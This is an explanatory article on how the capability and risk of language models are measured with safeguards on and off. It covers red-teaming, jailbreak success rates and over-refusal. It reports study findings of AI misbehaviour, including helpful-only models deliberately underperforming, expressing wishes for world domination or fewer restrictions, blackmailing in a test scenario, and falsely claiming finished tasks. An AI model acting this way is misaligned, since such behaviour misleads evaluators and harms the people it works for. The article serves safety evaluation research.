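# Capability and Risk in Language Models under Safety Constraints

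## What capability, risk and safety constraints are

A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text how to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do agents, which are programs that work through long jobs with little supervision. Some of the skills that make these models useful also make them hazardous. For example, a model that can find security flaws in a company's software for the company can also find them for a thief. Developers therefore limit what their models will do. They train a model to refuse certain requests, add filters, or restrict access to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. A safety constraint is any such measure that lowers risk. A safeguard is a safety constraint that acts while someone is using the model, such as a filter that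 blocks a request.

Comparing language models under safety constraints means asking how capable each model is and how much harm might result from it. One answer doesn't settle the other, and a few definitions help to keep them separate.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A student might ask a language model "What is protein?", while someone else might ask it for a workable plan to produce a virus that causes disease in people.

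Capability is how well a model performs a task when it tries and nothing stops it. This means whether the explanation is correct and clear in the student's case, and whether the plan would work in competent hands in the virus case. A model that refuses the virus request may still be able to answer it, so a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell how good the answer would have been.

Propensity is how often a model chooses a harmful or forbidden action when it could take it. A rough way to measure it is to give a model the virus request a hundred times in different wordings and count how often it complies. Propensity also covers what a model does unasked, such as working around a rule to finish a job sooner. Some writers use the word more broadly. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a European Union rulebook that developers of general-purpose AI can sign, counts a tendency to hallucinate,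 or make things up, as a propensity, so a model's answer to the student's question could also reveal one.

Researchers can measure a model's propensities, or behavioral tendencies, separately from its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced tests for four such tendencies, including risk aversion and giving opinions on subjects one knows little about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies predictably affected how well the systems did their tasks.

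Risk is the likelihood of harm from a model in use, weighted by how severe the harm would be. The student's question carries almost no risk, however the model answers. The virus request could lead to very severe harm, so even a small likelihood matters. That likelihood depends on much more than the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group to a gate. The skill, money, materials and access they already have form a ladder, and a model adds rungs. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet when 153 people tried multistage work in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference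 to whether they completed it. Newer models may do better, but a good written protocol is still not enough to produce a virus.

One way to see how the three ideas fit together is to list what has to happen before the virus request leads to harm. Someone with bad intentions has to be able to ask, the model has to comply, the answer has to get past any filter, and it has to make the difference between failure and success. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, then

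$$\text{risk} = P(\text{ask}) \times P(\text{comply}) \times P(\text{pass the filter}) \times P(\text{make the difference}) \times \text{severity}$$

Propensity affects the second factor. Capability mainly affects the fourth, which also depends on what the person already has. Halving any one factor halves the risk. The formula is simplified, since it leaves out repeated attempts by a determined person and harm that a model causes on its own initiative. But it shows why a very capable model can pose little risk, and where a developer might intervene.

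### Where a constraint can act

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, surveyed its members' methods in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Most of these methods act on the model's weights, the systems around the model, or access to it.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. A developer can limit capability by filtering the training data, for example by leaving out detailed material on weapons, so that the model never learns it. Filtering is imprecise because the biology that helps someone modify a pathogen also helps someone develop a vaccine. A model may also piece together what the developer removed from harmless material that stayed in. Safety training aims at propensity. The developer shows the model examples of good refusals, or rewards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. According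 to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods of this kind change surface behaviour without altering the model's capabilities, and further training on sometimes just dozens of harmful examples can undo them. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the training, can also succeed without changing the weights.

At this level, the usual unconstrained version is a helpful-only model, which its developer trains to comply with every request and uses to test what the weights can do without refusals. This training doesn't restore knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data, so the model can still be constrained in that respect.

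Some safeguards work outside the model and leave its weights unchanged. The most important is the classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. A typical classifier scores each text for how dangerous it looks and acts when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the virus requests, but also more of the students' requests. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats setting several thresholds at once as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the system should be as helpful as possible while each risk stays within a set limit.

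When safeguards block a request, a weaker model can answer it instead, which is called a fallback. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses fallbacks in Claude Fable, the public version of a model whose less restricted version, Claude Mythos, is available to vetted users. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a writer at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the safeguards passed him to a weaker model. Within days the same question got a normal answer. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal. This was a mild case, since the weaker model would still have replied.

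This level also includes system instructions, which the developer places in front of every conversation and which can be an easy way to change behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos reports that safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. "Unconstrained" at this level means that the classifiers are off or the instructions are missing. The weights are unchanged, including the effects of any refusal training.

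Access constraints limit who can use a model. A developer may verify users' identities, release a model in stages, or offer different versions to different groups. In terms of access, an unconstrained model is one that anybody can use. The extreme case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the original filters and can train it to stop refusing requests.

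Vetting users often replaces other constraints. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model version for verified medical researchers, with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens so that they can work on vaccines. This version is still constrained, because access to it is more tightly limited than access to the public one.

In the System Card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one passage and more permissive ones in another. Its tests found that the model still refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models. The European *Code of Practice for GPAI* avoids this ambiguity. It calls for people who test for serious risks to have access to the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model. Otherwise, refusals could make a model look less capable than it is.

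### The capability–risk plane

On a plot with capability on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis, the best position is the bottom right. Each dot is one version of a model, so the same weights can appear as several dots, such as one with filters on and another with filters off. For a version with constraints, the horizontal position shows the capability that still reaches users. Here are five invented models, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

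| Invented model | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 5 |
| Birch | 60 | 15 |
| Cedar | 80 | 40 |
| Dogwood | 55 | 30 |
| Elm | 80 | 65 |

Nobody who cares only about these two measures has a reason to pick Dogwood, because Birch is both more capable and less risky. Elm loses to Cedar, which matches its capability at a lower risk. The technical term is that Birch dominates Dogwood and Cedar dominates Elm. Model A dominates model B if

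$$C_A \ge C_B \quad \text{and} \quad R_A \le R_B,$$

where C is capability and R is risk, and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. The models that no other model dominates make up the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Here they are Ash, Birch and Cedar. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives the same definition for accuracy and efficiency, with a proof that any finite set of models has exactly one frontier. The frontier depends on which models are in the set, however. It marks the best that anyone has built so far, which may be well short of the best possible, and a new model can push an old one off it.

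Suppose that Birch's developer lowers the threshold on its classifier. The classifier then blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless questions, and Birch moves to a capability of 50 and a risk of 10. This is a trade-off along the frontier. Some users will prefer the new Birch and some the old, and neither version dominates the other. Suppose instead that the developer builds a better classifier, which distinguishes the student from the would-be virus maker more reliably. Risk falls to 10 and capability stays at 60, so the new Birch dominates the old one and the frontier moves outward.

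Some changes trade usefulness for safety, while others improve one without reducing the other, and the two can be hard to tell apart. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents trained in many different ways. Those that did better on safety did worse on helpfulness, and a single trend line accounted for 77% of the variation. Even training for both goals at once only moved the agents to another point on that line. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured how much usefulness is lost to safety training in different languages, and suggests that much of the loss was avoidable because it came from training recipes designed mainly around English. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer classifier blocks with Fable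 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and that the company considers the new safeguards as robust as the old. If so, usefulness improved without a loss of safety. But a looser filter would also have blocked less, so the number of blocks has to be considered alongside a test of robustness.

Published charts of real models often plot over-refusal instead of capability. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) includes such a chart for its test of requests about national security and public safety. Solar Open, a Korean model, rarely complied with harmful requests but refused about 19% of harmless ones, the highest share of any model in the test. Several open-weight models instead complied with too many harmful requests. No model both complied with fewer than 15% of the harmful requests and refused fewer than 2% of the harmless ones. Over-refusal is only part of the capability a constraint can take away, since a model may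 also answer a harmless question less well than it did before.

### Three views of how capability and risk are related

One view is that lowering a model's risk also lowers its capability. Another is that models become more dangerous as they become more capable. A third is that equally capable models can differ widely in risk.

The three views are compatible because they answer partly different questions. The claim that lowering risk reduces capability is about one model before and after its developer adds a constraint, as with Birch at its two thresholds. The claim that risk rises with capability is about weaker and stronger models, and the pattern is clearest when their constraints are off. The claim about equal capability is about models like Cedar and Elm, which have similar capability but very different risk. All three claims hold among the invented models: Birch loses capability at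 its lower threshold, risk rises from Ash to Birch to Cedar, and Elm is much riskier than Cedar.

Propensity is only one factor in risk, so some findings that seem to conflict can both be right. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists, among the things that contribute to the gravest risks, that they increase with a model's capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested how readily models use dangerous tools, found that propensity had little to do with general capability, as measured by a popular rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. A very capable model that almost never complies with a harmful request may be safe in its developer's hands but much less safe once somebody has trained the refusals away.

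## How capability and risk are measured with safeguards on and off

Testing a language model with its safeguards off shows what the weights can do, while testing it with them on shows what a customer gets. In the system card it published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure underlying capability and Fable 5 to measure what the public would experience, and it noted which model it used for each test.

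### Capability

Most capability scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems from real projects, and human engineers have confirmed that each one has a solution.

The scoring rule can greatly change a benchmark result. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model reads a description of a known security flaw and tries to reproduce it. Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced the right flaw in 78.1% of tasks but caused a crash of any kind in 95.7%. Benchmarks also contain mistakes. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 90% on the hidden tests. Benchmarks also eventually become too easy to distinguish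 between strong models, which is why Anthropic plans to stop reporting GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it can pass a task and later fail the same one. Testers therefore run several trials and report the average. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Anthropic ran each of 89 tasks five times, which makes 445 trials. If a model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent trials, the standard error of its score is

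$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for a score of 80% on 500 tasks is about 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point gap between two models may be due to chance. The real uncertainty is often larger, because five trials of one task give less information than single trials of five tasks. Testers run fewer long tasks because they are expensive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to about 80%.

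The average is the right figure for a customer who wants a job done once. Someone who can keep trying until an attempt works should care about the chance of at least one success in k tries, which is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. This matters more for hazardous skills than for most others, because an attacker can often discard the failures.

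Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capability. Testers can give the model more time, better instructions or better tools. Anthropic changed the software that connects models to Terminal-Bench because the old version timed out 2.7 times as often at one setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the benchmark's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did, even with the same software and settings. The UK institute expected its own results to improve if models could produce more text before a run ended. A capability score is therefore best read as a lower bound, because more effort at elicitation may raise the same model's score.

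### Helpful-only models and their side effects

Because refusals can hide hazardous skills, developers test for those skills with helpful-only versions of their models. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its expert red-teaming, its trials with human participants and its automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final version for tests of biological sequence design, which the model showed no tendency to refuse. Anthropic didn't directly compare the two versions' performance, so its results rely partly on its expectation that their dangerous capabilities are similar.

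The training resembles ordinary safety training with the goal reversed. A developer shows the model examples of full answers to requests it would normally refuse, then rewards it for complying with further requests. Mixing in ordinary material such as math problems helps the model keep its other skills.

Removing a model's refusals can also change its other behavior. In 2026, researchers examined helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with two altered versions of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found many side effects. One of the Qwen versions, called Jinx, suggested criminal acts and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the models endorsed users' delusions, and most kept helping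 with harmful requests even when their system instructions told them to refuse.

The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 was much more likely than the normal version to deliberately do badly at simple arithmetic when a good score would have worked against a goal the researchers had given it. Either behavior could make a model look less dangerous in capability tests than it is. Anthropic saw a milder form of this in Mythos 5, whose helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, but judged that this didn't affect its conclusions.

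To find the cause, the researchers trained their own helpful-only models from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Simple training on compliance reproduced many of the same problems, and misaligned behaviour generally increased as training went on. Training on the same amount of harmless data didn't have this effect. They then added questions about the model's character, based on a written description of how a well-behaved helpful-only assistant should act. This reduced most of the problems and kept compliance high. But the models still tended to agree with deluded users, and those also trained on invented documents about the character deliberately underperformed more often.

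Emergent misalignment occurs when training on something narrow makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported it in GPT-4o after training on bad advice, for example about car maintenance, but not after training on good advice. It also occurred in a helpful-only GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The effect seems to vary a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" among 12 open models. Neither paper's main experiments train a model to comply, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of helpful-only training. Still, a tester can learn a good deal about a model's capability from its helpful-only version, but much less about the propensities of the public version.

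### Risk

There is no single test of risk. Testers measure parts of it, and each measure has its own denominator.

| Measure | What testers count | Denominator | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | Harmful answers | Harmful requests sent | Grading mistakes |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that work | Attempts, or tasks attacked | Weak or unrepresentative attackers |
| Propensity rate | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs of a simulated task | Artificial scenarios |
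| Human uplift | Extra success among people who have the model | People or teams in each group | Very small groups |
| Red-teaming findings | Weaknesses found, and how serious they are | Hours or attempts | Testers' skill and time |

**Compliance with harmful requests.** The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Anthropic instead publishes the share that do not, for requests in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.46% without system instructions, so its compliance rate was 2.54%.

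Another AI model usually does the grading, because there are too many answers for people to read. Suppose the true compliance rate is r, the grader catches a share s of the harmful answers, and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. The measured rate is then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r\,s + (1-r)\,f$$

If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the measured rate is almost 3%, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are safe. Small differences between well-behaved models can therefore come largely from grader errors.

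Results for single messages can also be much better than results for conversations. When a single message suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, Opus 4.8 responded safely 99.21% of the time. In longer conversations on the subject, it behaved appropriately from start to finish in 61% of them (plus or minus ten points). Part of a gap like this arises because one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each reply right would get 16 in a row right about 61% of the time.

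**Attack success rate** is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which someone trying to defeat a model's defences succeeds. The two rates can differ widely. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and two succeeded, a rate of 0.002%. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could try each task many times, got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of its tasks, Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. A rate per attempt is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an attacker can make. At 1% per attempt, 300 independent attempts succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

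An average can also hide the worst cases. When OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's models, it scored them on the most harmful tenth of the attempts. If 2 of 20 attempts succeed completely, the attack success rate is 10%, but the model gets the lowest score, zero, on this measure. That is closer to what an attacker experiences, since an attacker will use whatever works.

Propensity tests count how often a model breaks a rule in a simulated task where breaking it would help. Nobody asks the model for anything harmful. *PropensityBench* runs this kind of test with dangerous tools. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research built 13 test environments of this kind. In one, the model gets an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each environment 100 times per model, then averaged the 13 rates.

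An average misbehaviour rate can hide a severe failure in one environment. Across thirteen environments, a model that always misbehaves in one and never in the others averages 7.7%, the same as a model that misbehaves 7.7% of the time in each. OpenAI therefore also published how many environments fell below certain rates. The larger uncertainty is how well rates from contrived scenarios reflect ordinary use. These scenarios are unusually stressful by design, which could exaggerate the problem, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

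**Human uplift studies.** Uplift is what a model adds to what people can already do. The simplest measure subtracts the success rate of people without the model from that of people with it:

$$U = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

Some studies report an odds ratio instead, like the 4.7 that CSIS cites for non-experts writing virus protocols. This is easy to misread as meaning that 4.7 times as many people succeed with the model. If 10% of people would succeed without the model, an odds ratio of 4.7 means that about 34% succeed with it. If 50% would succeed without it, about 82% succeed with it.

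These studies need people with rare skills, so the groups are often tiny. Anthropic's trial on new chemical agents compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. In a group of three, one unusually good performance can shift the result by a third. Sometimes every group has the model. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, all six teams used Mythos 5, and two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three that had one. Expert graders guessed that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams took 16 hours. The difference is striking, but it depends on the graders' guess.

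In red-teaming, testers attack a system or probe it for dangerous abilities, with more freedom than a benchmark allows. They report what they found, how serious it was and how long it took. If they found nothing, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort they made. Anthropic's private competition drew 2,000 submissions against Fable 5, and none succeeded. Even if those attempts were independent and typical of real attackers, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. They may well not have been typical, since participants couldn't use highly automated attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's testers took only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer some single harmful questions about hacking, but by its release they had not reliably got it to complete long tasks.

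### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has a compliance rate of zero but is useless, so a score on harmful requests means little by itself. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Good test sets use harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because almost any model will answer an ordinary request, such as one for a cake recipe.

Anthropic's figures show why compliance and over-refusal rates should be reported together. Adding the system instructions from its consumer app cut Opus 4.8's compliance rate from 2.54% to 1.21%, while over-refusal rose from 0.35% to 0.49%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, compliance fell only from 2.29% to 1.71%, and over-refusal more than doubled, from 0.40% to 0.91%. The compliance rates alone show an improvement for both models, but not that Sonnet 4.6's smaller improvement came with a larger rise in over-refusal.

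Over-refusal rates below 1% can still matter, because nearly all real requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and it refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest. It refuses 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it refuses are harmless.

The main source of error is how test questions are labeled. Whether a question about drug doses or network security is harmless depends on who is asking, and the developer who writes the test has to decide. Partial answers are also hard to count. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, most of Fable 5's "refusals" were partial answers. The model often wrote part of a one-sided essay and then added counterarguments, or gave a balanced overview. A count of refusals may also be too low if a classifier quietly sends harmless questions to a weaker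 model, because the user still gets an answer.

### Three ways to score a blocked answer

Blocked answers also complicate capability scores. Suppose a model's classifier blocks 20 questions on a 100-question test. The model answers the other 80 and gets 72 right, and a weaker fallback model answers the 20 blocked questions and gets 12 right. The tester can score this in three ways.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
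|---|---|---|
| A blocked answer is a failure | 72 / 100 | 72% |
| The fallback model's answer counts | (72 + 12) / 100 | 84% |
| Blocked questions are left out | 72 / 80 | 90% |

The first rule suits a business whose software gets no answer when the classifier blocks a request. The second suits users of an app that switches models automatically. Leaving out the blocked questions is meant to measure the stronger model alone, but it changes the test. Suppose the model would have answered 16 of the 20 blocked questions correctly with the classifier off. Its score on the full test would be 88%, lower than the 90% from the shortened test, because the blocked questions were harder than the rest.

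The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose a rival with no classifier gets 85 of the 100 questions right, including 70 of the 80 that the first model's classifier let through and 15 of the 20 it blocked. The rival wins easily under the first rule and narrowly under the second. If the tester leaves out the blocked questions for both models, the rival loses, 87.5% to 90%. Comparing the first model's 90% with the rival's 85% would be unfair, because the 90% covers only the 80 unblocked questions and the 85% covers all 100.

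*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes testers using all of these rules. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combined index, counted the fallback model's answers when it tested Fable 5. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with fallback answers and another with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% under the first rule and 55.56% under the second. The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs, reported the tasks that Fable 5 did alone separately from the combined result. Separating them took some work because the weaker model could take over mid-task and the switch appeared only in a separate log. Anthropic's own scores for Fable 5 include fallback answers, but it gave no ProgramBench score because the classifiers block the kind of work that benchmark consists of.

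### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models for the exercise, but the models kept their refusal training. The results therefore reflect the models' own behaviour more than that of finished products such as ChatGPT.

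*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. A helpful-only Opus 4 played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A normal Opus 4 then scored them, almost always without information identifying the model being tested. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than the team expected, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were similarly cautious. o3's caution came with more inappropriate refusals, in about 4% of these deliberately extreme conversations, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. Bowman and colleagues attach no meaning to the absolute scores, which depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, and look only for clear differences between models. Some of those differences also depended on the tester. o3 no longer did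 better than the Claude models when a different automated tester chose its own lines of questioning.

OpenAI's half included a test of resistance to attacks, with 60 questions in roughly 20 variations each. All the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, resisted well, though the Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the supposed failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of that gap. In one case, a landlord wanted a respectable way to turn away tenants he disliked. Sonnet 4 declined and then listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, which the grader marked as a success. Opus 4 gave a similar list without declining first, and the grader marked that as a failure. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the others, and the grader errors were too few to change that.

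When the models had to answer factual questions without looking anything up, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time and so made few false statements. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers about real people but also made more things up. The ranking therefore depends on whether false statements or correct answers are counted.

Each company's tests suited some models better than others. Anthropic's software for giving models tools suited Claude, while GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all transcripts. OpenAI had developed many of its hardest tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which may have made them easier for Claude. Both companies warned against exact comparisons for reasons like these. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to change the scenario to run it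 on those two models, so their rates can't be compared with those of the other models. The rates also leave out other wrongdoing, which was common among models that didn't blackmail.

OpenAI also noticed that the Claude models seemed to resist some attacks only because they hadn't understood the request. A tester who counts successful attacks can't tell this lack of understanding from good judgement, and a more capable model would probably lose the protection it gives.

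## The view that lowering risk costs capability

Making a language model less harmful requires stopping it from doing some things, and some of those things are useful to somebody. This is the simplest reason to think that safety reduces capability. People who hold this view also cite a short mathematical argument and several experiments. In one experiment, safety training roughly halved a model's scores in maths and science. The loss is usually called the safety tax. The main reply is that its size depends on the safety method.

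### A budget for risk

Suppose a developer sets a risk budget, b, and looks for the most useful model that stays within it. Let π stand for one complete version of the model, with its weights, filters and instructions, and let Π be the set of all the versions the developer knows how to build. If U is usefulness and R is risk, the best the developer can do is

$$V(b) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} U(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \le b$$

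Now the developer tightens the budget from b to a smaller amount, b′. Every version that meets the new budget also met the old one, so the developer could have chosen it before. The best choice under the new budget therefore can't beat the best choice under the old one:

$$V(b') \le V(b) \quad \text{whenever} \quad b' < b$$

For any model and any measures of usefulness and risk, a stricter limit on risk can't increase the maximum usefulness achievable with the same options. In the same way, a shopper with less money can't get a better basket from the same shop at the same prices.

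Here is an invented example, in which the developer decides which kinds of request the model answers.

| Kind of request | Usefulness if answered | Risk if answered | Usefulness per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60 | 0 | no risk |
| General biology | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Modifying a pathogen | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

With a risk budget of 17, the model can answer everything and has a usefulness of 100. With a budget of 7, it no longer answers the pathogen requests, and its usefulness falls to 95. Usefulness falls to 80 with a budget of 2 and to 60 with a budget of 0. Removing the first ten units of risk lowers usefulness by 5 points, and removing the last two lowers it by 20. A sensible developer starts with the risk whose removal lowers usefulness least per unit, so each further unit removed lowers usefulness by at least as much as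 the one before.

The cost of the last unit of risk removed is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. To find it, the developer stops treating the budget as a strict limit and charges a price of λ for each unit of risk above it:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = U(\pi) - \lambda\,(R(\pi) - b)$$

If the price is too low, the best version goes over budget. If it is too high, the best version gives up more usefulness than it has to. At the right price, λ*, the best version under the charge is also the best version within the budget, and

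$$V(b) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \max_{\pi} \big[\,U(\pi) - \lambda R(\pi)\,\big] + \lambda b \Big\}$$

The budget appears only in the last term, so loosening it by a tiny amount raises V by λ* times that amount. In the example, λ* is 10 for budgets below 2, 3 between 2 and 7, 0.5 between 7 and 17, and zero above 17, because the model then already answers everything. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also interprets the multiplier as the sensitivity of the goal to a change in the limit.

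V can never rise as the budget tightens, but interpreting λ* as the rate at which V falls requires assuming that returns diminish, as they do in the example. They will if the developer can mix versions of the model, for instance by having it answer a random half of the troubleshooting requests.

Developers can weigh helpfulness against harm directly in training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method called Safe RLHF, which uses separate comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harm to train two models. One scores how helpful an answer is (r), and the other scores how harmful it is (c). The developer then trains the language model to maximise r − λc, raising λ when average harm is over a set limit and lowering it when average harm is under. At λ = 2, an answer with r = 3 and c = 1 scores 1, and a safer answer with r = 2 and c = 0 scores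 2, so training favours the safer one. At λ = 0.5, the riskier answer scores 2.5 and the safer one still scores 2, so training favours the riskier one. Because the limit applies to average harm, many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same idea while a model is answering, without retraining it. Adding a penalty for harm reduces the search over every possible way of responding to a search for one number, λ, which sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is then the original model, adjusted to favor answers whose reward is high after the penalty is subtracted.

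### What the argument leaves out

Mathematically, the best achievable usefulness can't rise as the budget shrinks, but it may stay the same. If the budget is looser than it needs to be, λ* is zero and tightening it slightly doesn't reduce usefulness.

The argument also assumes a fixed set of versions, but that set grows whenever somebody invents a better method. The improved classifier, for example, made Birch safer without making it less useful. If a similar classifier cut the risk of the troubleshooting requests from 5 to 2.5, a risk budget of 4.5 would allow a usefulness of 95, compared with 87.5 under the old methods.

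Training rarely reaches the optimum in practice. If a model has a usefulness of 70 at a risk of 7, where a usefulness of 95 was possible, it can become both safer and more useful. When a model's scores fall after safety training, the formula can't show how much of the fall comes from poor training.

The mathematics also gives no reason to expect losses in unrelated subjects. The best version in the example no longer fulfills the pathogen requests but answers everyday questions exactly as well as before. If a model gets worse at geometry after learning to refuse requests about weapons, the most likely cause is how the developer trained it.

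### What safety training did to reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found losses of this kind in *Safety Tax*. They added safety training to s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, three open models that had already gone through reasoning training. All three were built from the same Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. This order of training is a simplified version of the one DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

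The safety training consisted of five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with short, fixed reasoning and a flat refusal. SafeChain uses long reasoning about each question. To test safety, the team gave each model 1,000 new harmful prompts, and another model judged the answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers judged harmful. To test reasoning, the team used AIME 2024 (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (maths problems).

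| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe on this test but left it less capable than it was before reasoning training. The average is imprecise because a third of it comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems. But the fall from 91.6% to 48.8% on 500 maths problems is far too large to be due to chance.

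SafeChain lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point for each point it took off the harmful score, and DirectRefusal by about half a point. This fits the idea that each further reduction in risk takes away more capability as the remaining risk shrinks, although the two datasets differ in much more than how far they lower the harmful score.

The other two models lost accuracy too. On GPQA, DirectRefusal lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 55.6% to 40.4% and its harmful score from 50.7 to 6.3. SafeChain lowered its accuracy by only one point, but its harmful score fell only to 42.1. For LIMO-32B, DirectRefusal cut accuracy from 49.5% to 34.9% and the harmful score from 29.5 to 1.2. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by eight points, and its harmful score rose slightly to 30.5. LIMO-32B therefore lost accuracy without becoming safer, which can't happen when a developer chooses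 the best model within a risk budget.

One of the team's examples shows the same problem on a small scale. When asked for the "f word" in Spanish, s1.1-32B worked it out after several hundred words of thought. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

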